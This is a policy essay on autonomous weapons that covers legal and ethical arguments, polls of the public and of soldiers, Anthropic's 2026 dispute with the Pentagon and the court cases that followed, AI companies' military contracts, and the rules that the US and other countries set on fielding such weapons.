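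Heller then applies this to an example that Human Rights Watch had used against machines. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them. Human Rights Watch argued that a human soldier would recognise the game and the mother's fear. Heller concedes that a person is better able than a machine to recognise play if the guns look real. But he asks readers to imagine a terrified recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die. That recruit may not understand the scene in time, even though he is capable of understanding it.

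He argues that machines avoid these failings and that their sensors and software keep improving, while human judgement in combat does not. He thinks the law mostly requires recognising objects and behaviour, such as a uniform or raised hands. He accepts that machines may never judge military advantage well, but doubts that people do it much better. If machines come to comply with the law better than soldiers do, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would oblige armies to use them. Trabucco and Heller wrote in an earlier article, *Beyond the Ban* (2022), that banning such machines would then mean preferring more death to less, merely because humans were doing the killing.

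Heller objects that critics compare real machines with ideal humans, and he is right that a fair comparison needs real soldiers. But he comes close to idealising the machines. His evidence for them includes a commercial system that sorts pictures of clothes and other consumer goods with about 95 per cent accuracy, which is a very different task from recognising a muddy uniform through branches.

His confidence also varies. He opens by calling it "only a matter of time" before machines comply better than soldiers, but concludes that nothing guarantees they ever will and that it is "difficult to exclude the possibility". This more cautious claim is easier to defend. Trabucco and Heller themselves found that nobody had systematically compared the two. They proposed listing the mental tasks each legal rule requires, estimating how well people and machines perform them now and might later, and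 identifying the situations in which each does better. The comparison could also include a tired recruit using software that identifies the guns as toys, since he would still be there to notice the mother.

### What would survive a machine that obeyed the law

If Heller's prediction is right, and autonomous weapons cause fewer wrongful deaths, the responsibility argument loses most of its force because there are fewer cases in which nobody is to blame. An officer whose weapon kills the enemy soldiers it was sent to kill can accept responsibility for their deaths in much the way that an artillery officer does.

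The mercy argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on machines breaking the law. A machine that carried out every lawful attack without hesitating would leave no room for mercy. Heller suspects that some critics fear machines will be better soldiers than people, because these critics want less killing, including lawful killing. He means this partly as a criticism, but wanting less killing is a coherent position. The worry about a government deleting the rules also still holds, because a machine would follow the law only as long as its owners wanted it to.

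The dignity objection also survives, though comparing autonomous weapons with shells and torpedoes weakens it somewhat. People who believe that a machine should not kill a person must either condemn a good deal of ordinary artillery fire too, or base their case on what using such a machine expresses. Heller calls their belief "an article of faith", which one either accepts or rejects, but the comparison shows that it can be tested. Most of them may also be willing to set the belief aside if that saved enough lives. Heller quotes the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argue that a machine cannot act for the right moral reasons but allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh this. Others, such as Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, hold that no improvement in performance could override dignity.

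One consequentialist objection would grow stronger if machines reduced deaths among a country's own soldiers and foreign civilians. Democracies are less willing to fight when they expect such deaths, so these machines would make it easier to start wars. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection, but points out that it applies equally to bombers, long-range rockets and anything else that keeps soldiers out of danger.

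None of these surviving arguments sharply distinguishes targeting people from targeting vehicles with people inside. A weapon that targets vehicles can kill the driver of an armoured personnel carrier while he sits at the controls, and a weapon that targets people can kill him if he climbs out to mend a track. In both cases, a machine that does not understand what a life is made the final selection, and the officer who launched it did not know the driver was there. The argument about war becoming easier does not distinguish between the two deaths either.

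The objection from mercy is somewhat weaker against weapons that target vehicles than against those that target people. A human gunner who fires at a closed vehicle cannot see the driver's face, so replacing the gunner with a machine removes less opportunity for mercy. The objection from dignity applies only to weapons that target people if the wrong lies in building a machine that treats the shape of a human being as the signal to attack, since an anti-vehicle weapon would attack the vehicle even if it were empty. But the driver may reasonably feel no more respected by a weapon that takes no account of him than by one that registers him as a target.

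The ICRC considers the ethical concerns most acute for weapons that target people directly, but it recognises that they might also justify limits on weapons that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. A footnote to its position, ICRC (2021), quotes an earlier study as saying that similar concerns could arise over military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside. The practical problems of identification and surrender are firmer reasons for treating people differently from objects, but a perfect machine would remove them.

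## What the public, soldiers and companies will accept

Moral arguments restrain an army only if they persuade somebody it depends on, such as voters, its own troops or the companies that sell it software. Most survey respondents oppose autonomous weapons, but it is less clear how firmly they hold that view or whether it affects what armies buy.

### What polls have asked

The largest surveys come from Ipsos, a market research company working for the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports an online survey of 20,505 people aged 16 to 74 in 28 countries, conducted around the end of 2020. On average, 61 per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent had no opinion. Opposition was also 61 per cent in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*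 (2019), up from 56 per cent in 2017.

The question described these weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones then in use, and asked how people felt about using them in war. It did not specify whether the targets would be infantry, tanks or missiles. In the earlier survey, about two-thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable.

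Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) describes a YouGov survey in ten European countries, also commissioned by the campaign. Roughly three in four respondents agreed that their country "should work towards an international ban". It was easy to agree because the question didn't include any possible drawback of a ban, such as facing an enemy that ignored it.

Campaigners use such poll figures as legal evidence as well as political support. Under the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war, "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Both sides therefore have a reason to care how pollsters word their questions.

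### What changes people's answers

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, thought earlier surveys had asked about autonomous weapons without giving any context. His paper *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two experiments that gave Americans different information before asking their opinion. People were more willing to develop the weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect US troops.

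Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. Horowitz defended his experiment in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), while accepting that Carpenter had shown widespread opposition. Their results are compatible, since people dislike the weapons in general and many will accept them for a good enough reason. But it is disputed whether these weapons would protect friendly troops.

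*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka with a large sample of Americans, examined three worries about autonomous weapons: accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, respondents were averse to the weapons at first but quickly came to favour them when told that they were less likely than human-operated weapons to misidentify a target. Explicit mentions of command responsibility or dignity had little effect.

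This seems to contradict the Ipsos respondents who said that machines should not be allowed to kill. People who select a moral objection in a survey may be expressing a general unease, much of which disappears once they believe the machine makes fewer mistakes. Respondents may also have had dignity in mind already, in which case a reminder would change little. Either way, the experiment suggests that much of the public's objection, unlike Heyns's, depends on how well the technology works.

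In an earlier experiment, the researchers also found that approval of a strike fell as the weapon became more autonomous, but respondents blamed commanders and operators just as much. Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's choice. Ordinary Americans apparently do blame someone, but the experiment doesn't show that the blame is fair.

An army could therefore win over much of the public by announcing a low error rate. People would have to take that figure on trust, because no one has yet run the kind of fair comparison between soldiers and machines described earlier.

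These results may not apply widely. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that existing experiments have questioned almost only Americans and often made the targets terrorists, which may inflate approval. Rosendorf and his colleagues therefore designed a new experiment for the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

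None of these surveys asked separately about weapons that target people and weapons that target vehicles, so they cannot show whether the public cares about the difference. The ICRC's proposed treaty depends on that difference. A respondent who opposes "lethal autonomous weapons" might accept one that attacks only tanks, or might object to that too.

### What soldiers think

If fear of friendly fire drives opposition, soldiers should be more opposed than civilians. Carpenter (2013) surveyed about 1,000 Americans for *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* and found that veterans, serving troops and people with relatives in the military opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops opposed them most, but a representative sample of that size would include only about half a dozen of them, so the result for the wider military group is more reliable.

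Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed several hundred trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. The more independently a robot could make decisions, the less willing the trainees were to deploy alongside it. They were at the start of their careers, and few of them can have worked with such a machine.

Neither survey shows that soldiers answered as they did because they feared being shot by their own side. A soldier might equally dislike handing over a decision he thinks belongs to his profession, or think it dishonourable to kill an enemy this way. To separate these motives, a researcher could independently vary the stated risks to friendly troops and to civilians, then see which changed soldiers' answers more.

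Soldiers' use of imperfect equipment may be better evidence of what they will accept than their opinions about hypothetical robots. In Kogler's live-fire test, soldiers who knew that their identification device missed some friends still relied on it in poor light. That suggests they would judge an autonomous weapon partly by comparing it with the alternative, and might accept a flawed one if they were short of troops or could not see the enemy.

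### Safeguards, a reworded notice and a cancelled contract

Fear of mistakes has changed at least one weapon: DoDAAM added a password lock to its Super aEgis II sentry gun because buyers were worried. The buyers were armed forces and other security customers, who had no evident moral objection to shooting intruders and could refuse to buy the gun. The lock did not remove the underlying capability, so a desperate enough customer could presumably ask for a version without it.

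Public criticism had a smaller effect on the US Army's Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS) project. In February 2019 the army invited companies to discuss AI that would help armoured vehicle crews find and aim at targets. In its public notice, the army said that vehicles would be able to "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than with the existing manual process. In military language, "engage" means attack, so a reader could easily conclude that the software would shoot.

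After the news site Quartz reported on the notice, the army reworded it to say that the project remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that nothing in the notice changed that policy. Officials told reporters that a soldier would still decide whether to fire. If that had been the plan all along, the criticism led the army to correct a misleading description but not to change the machine. It also made the army state publicly that a human would make the decision, which critics could quote if the design later changed.

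Employees have sometimes achieved more. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote in a passage reprinted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge in 2025.

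### Anthropic's refusal

The most serious clash so far began over contract terms. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had supplied US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the company's terms for military users had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It also records that the Pentagon had nonetheless given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

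That autumn the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

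Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a mostly practical reason for the refusal on weapons. Amodei wrote that the leading AI systems of the time were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He also doubted that such weapons could exercise the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make the systems more reliable.

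This objection was much narrower than that of Stop Killer Robots. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He would drop his objection if the machines became reliable enough and adequate safeguards were in place. He did not distinguish between attacking people and attacking vehicles. Vals AI's test, in which general-purpose models marked surrendering soldiers as targets, gives his worry some support.

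The Pentagon's main argument was that it, rather than Anthropic, should decide how the military used the models. Hegseth wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to them for every lawful purpose, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack could not wait for that. Michael also publicly called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported.

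Anthropic accepted that the department made military decisions and could choose another supplier, and it offered to help with the move. That position is compatible with the reasonable view that an elected government, not a company, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what military users asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model after delivery.

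### The penalty and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained about the company's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

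Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. Lin and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

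The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

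By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The department had cancelled its contracts and begun removing Claude, and MeriTalk reported that it kept moving away from Claude even after the California ruling. Relations with the rest of the government were less hostile. In the spring the company had discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using it. Neither ruling depended on whether an army should use autonomous weapons.

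### What the other companies signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026), and the company amended it. The amendment added wording on surveillance but did not change the clause on weapons.

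Google followed in late April, signing even though more than 600 employees had asked it to reject all classified work, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth, lists eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. She complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms.

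| Company | Published or reported terms on autonomous weapons | What the company can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No lethal autonomous warfare | Rely on the contract; it cannot see how the military uses the model |
| OpenAI | The AI will not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Run its own safety software in the cloud, keep staff involved, end the contract |
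| Google | The AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate human oversight | No right to veto lawful government operations |
| Six others | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Google and OpenAI both say they share Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The wording in the table is weaker. OpenAI's clause forbids only what another rule already requires humans to control, and Warren points out that no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Google's clause depends on the meaning of "appropriate". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

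OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) puts more weight on how OpenAI delivers the model. The military can reach it only through the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. This is an obstacle for a drone that flies without a radio link, and Anthropic's contract did not create it. It is less of an obstacle for a weapon that stays connected, since a remote model could in principle choose its targets. OpenAI says its software and staff would detect such use. It also says the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, so a later, looser policy would not apply.

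In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and the contest continued without it. Google had advanced in the contest but pulled out after an internal ethics review, Bloomberg reported. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to The Next Web.

### How strong a brake

A company's refusal can deny an army one product, and the Pentagon found replacements for Claude within hours. The refusal would matter more if every leading company insisted on the same terms, which may be why officials reportedly hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give way. For small attack drones, even a refusal by the whole industry might make little difference. The drones found in Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap civilian computers, and nothing in Kokhanovskyy's account suggests that his ten drones needed a model as large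 as Claude.

Staff protest seems to have lost force. In 2018 a staff letter helped persuade Google to leave a programme that analysed video, but in 2026 another failed to keep the company off the Pentagon's classified networks. The second letter had far fewer signatures, and by then competitors were eager for the work. Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. So did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, though people can object to the government's treatment of a supplier without opposing the weapons.

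Public opinion has had less visible effect than the views of soldiers or companies, and it is hard to name a weapon that an army gave up because of a poll. It may discourage governments from announcing autonomous weapons that target people, and the army's rewording of the ATLAS notice is consistent with that.

War weakens most of these pressures. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported. The order is evidence of judges' deference in wartime but weak evidence of what the public would tolerate. Horowitz's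 finding about protecting troops suggests that the public would also tolerate more.

The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. It has been fighting for survival since 2022 and, if Kokhanovskyy is right, has tried an autonomous attack on soldiers, yet officially it still requires a human to confirm each target. That restraint may come partly from fear of losing foreign support and doubts that the drones work well enough.

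War probably weakens the fear of friendly fire less than any other objection, because an army that ignores the risk loses its own soldiers within days. The buyers of the Super aEgis II acted on a similar fear without any campaign to persuade them. But fear of friendly fire gives a commander no reason to avoid using these weapons several kilometres behind enemy lines, where any soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender belong to the other side.

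## National rules on fielding weapons that select people

A government can also restrain its army by rule, whatever voters, soldiers or suppliers think. The most detailed public rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, including any that target people (except landmines). The officials can approve such weapons because the directive doesn't ban them. Nor does it require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe that it does one or the other.

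### Which weapons need senior approval

The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its starting point is that an autonomous weapon needs senior approval before development and again before fielding, on top of the ordinary checks on any new weapon. It then exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
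- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

Except for semi-autonomous weapons, the exemptions apply only if the weapon attacks "materiel targets", meaning military equipment.

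| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a soldier its pilot has selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Turret at a base that selects and shoots intruders on foot while a guard watches | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Yes | It is not defending anything |
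| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Yes | It is not defending anything, and its targets are people |
| Landmine | No | The directive does not cover mines |

A drone that targets tanks therefore needs the same approval as one that targets infantry. The directive treats people differently from objects mainly in close defence, where a supervised machine needs senior approval to fire at people but not at missiles or drones.

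The 2012 version stated this distinction more explicitly, exempting supervised defensive weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version dropped that phrase and limited the exemption to materiel targets, which has the same result for the turret at the base. The older phrase only sent weapons that select people to the senior officials for review, but it may have encouraged the belief in a ban, because an exception to an exemption is easy to mistake for a prohibition.

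Michael Horowitz, who ran the polling experiments described earlier, was working on this policy at the Pentagon when the new version of Directive 3000.09 appeared. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he told Breaking Defense. But in June 2026 an official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That seems to conflict with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

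### One squad or any soldier

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous matters a great deal, because a semi-autonomous weapon can attack people without senior approval. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) suggests that "any hostile soldier" would probably be too broad to count as such a group, but criticizes the Pentagon for not making clear how narrow a group must be. The directive is clearer on this point than the article allows, because its glossary excludes any "general class of targets", even one as narrow as a single model of tank. A weapon set to attack any enemy soldier it finds is therefore autonomous and needs approval.

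The article is right that narrower cases are uncertain. Its example is a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one, because no person would have judged whether a given tank belonged to the original formation.

The problem is worse with infantry. A soldier on foot can get 1.8 kilometres away in 20 minutes, and software often fails to recognise the same pedestrian from the air. If an operator selected "the squad in that farmhouse", a drone that arrived late would have little means of telling those eight men from others nearby. In practice it would be attacking a general class of people, even though its paperwork described a specific group.

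### What the officials have to verify

The first review takes place before "formal development", which for most programmes begins after engineers complete a preliminary design. Research and early prototypes need no senior approval. Three officials have to agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. In the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners advises the officials.

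At the first review, the officials mostly examine the design and the plans. They have to verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for instructions
- the design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets
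- the design reduces the chance and the consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and hacking
- the developers have plans for realistic tests, and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles if the weapon uses AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before the officials allow fielding, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Someone must monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and the lawyers must finish their review.

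These requirements address many of the faults described in earlier sections. Developers of a drone like the ones Kokhanovskyy says flew near Bakhmut would struggle to meet several of the requirements. Without a radio link, the drone could not request instructions, so it would have to break off by itself when it ran out of time or left its area. It could do this only while its navigation worked. Monitoring would also be difficult because the drone might leave no record of what it had attacked. But neither difficulty would automatically disqualify it.

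The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. That is sensible, since overly strict rules can also lead to deaths, but it leaves three officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. The definition of an unintended attack includes friendly fire, because it covers force against anyone the commander did not mean to target. The directive has no separate test of whether a weapon can recognise a surrender, so that question would fall mainly to the lawyers.

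"Appropriate" human judgement is also open to interpretation. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A commander who carefully chooses the area, the time and the target profile might meet this standard without seeing the person the weapon kills.

### How often the review has been used

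DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the policy, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The prospect of a review may have discouraged the armed forces from proposing such weapons, or they may not have wanted any, or they may have designed every weapon to fit an exemption. The public record does not show which explanation is right. After the 2023 revision, the department would not discuss its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

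That revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group and a flowchart. According to Breaking Defense, the revision imposed no major new limits, and supporters hoped the clearer procedure would make the process less daunting. An officer who had avoided proposing an autonomous weapon because nobody could explain the rules would now know where to submit a proposal.

The 2023 revision also removed a safeguard. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select new targets by itself. The old rule partly survives through the definitions, because a weapon deliberately built to select new targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and need approval. But the 2023 version no longer has an explicit design rule about what a weapon must not do when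 it loses communications.

Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no Pentagon statement denying that it had.

### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The deputy secretary alone can then let an anti-personnel autonomous weapon go ahead without either senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency. A waiver does not remove the separate requirement for a legal review, and it cannot suspend the law of war.

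Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though part of the notice may be classified. This requirement appears to be the "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" that LawAI, a legal research institute, lists among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. An army could use a weapon many times in 30 days, so the committees may first learn of the weapon after it has killed people.

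### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time.

The deadline was 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, but the department could have issued one without making it public, so nobody outside the government can say whether the rules on human targets have changed. The memorandum contains no instructions about those rules.

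The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that an official who wanted fewer reviews could cite. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it as needed. Read strictly, that requirement would be harder for a drone flying without a communications link to meet than anything in the 2023 directive. Such a strict reading is doubtful, since the memorandum covers everything from office software to weapons.

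Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, feared that the rewrite would weaken the safeguards. He wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the rewrite would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians. The Office of Senator Gallego said he had warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego (2026) also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new office for such weapons, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

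### The Senate's proposal

The department can rewrite the directive at any time, because it is an internal order. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of it into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's pursuit of lethal autonomous weapons and wanted the department to use them as much as possible, but insisted on human responsibility.

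The text would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or stop an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets

The department would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An army that logged near misses among its own troops could begin to estimate how often its weapons endanger them, which would help fill the evidence gap described earlier. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check the weapons, but the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

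None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association lists is specific to weapons that target people. The supervision requirements may matter more. Nobody can supervise, stop or take over a drone in flight if it has no radio link, whatever its target. The bill on which the committee based its text, published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. Taken literally, this would rule out drones that fly without a radio link, which is the use of autonomy that Ukraine and Russia have found most attractive. Pentagon lawyers would probably argue that a weapon need only be capable of supervision, and the committee's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons would help their case.

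On 14 July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of beginning to consider the bill, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill's supporters tried again on 27 July. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* still referred to the bill by its Senate number, which suggests that it had not become law.

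According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House's draft would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about using force, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the rules were under revision, the Pentagon was setting up an organisation to acquire and use more of these machines. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer, and each service would set up its own branch, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

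Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon planned to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command needs authority from Congress. The Senate committee had included the command in its stalled bill, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if no legislation came.

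Despite its name, the command will not necessarily field weapons that select people. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which covers piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. The 2023 directive would also apply to the command, so its commanders could use a weapon only in the way the senior officials approved. But the Pentagon wants the command to have the buying powers of an armed service as well as a role in operations. The people asking for approval would then often be those who had promised to get drones to the front quickly, which could put pressure on the review.

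### Ukraine and other countries

Ukraine's position is simpler than the American one and, on paper, stricter. It requires a person to confirm each target, whether a soldier or a tank. An autonomous anti-personnel weapon could not meet that requirement, but it could receive approval under the US directive.

| Country | Stated policy | Wording on people as targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Senior approval for most autonomous weapons | Supervised defensive weapons are exempt only against "materiel targets" |
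| Ukraine | A person confirms each target | None; the rule covers people and objects alike |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets | None |
| Russia | People keep control, by means that each state chooses | None in public |
| China | Opposes a narrowly defined class of lethal autonomous weapons | None separate from that definition |
| Israel | No public directive like the Pentagon's; relies on existing law | None in public |
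| South Korea | No public directive like the Pentagon's | None in public |

The British defence ministry's policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires human involvement, which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. An officer who confined a drone to one trench for ten minutes might therefore meet the requirement, even if the drone then chose which soldiers to attack. The British government has also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. What that excludes depends on the meaning of "fully", and Britain has used an unusually narrow definition before.

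China's definition is narrower still. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described the weapons it considers unacceptable as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features, a drone that targets soldiers but switches itself off after ten minutes would not count as unacceptable. Russia's defence ministry adopted a policy on AI in weapons in 2022, which Russian diplomats have described as keeping people in control. That description is hard to reconcile with the V2U if the Ukrainian analysis of captured drones is right.

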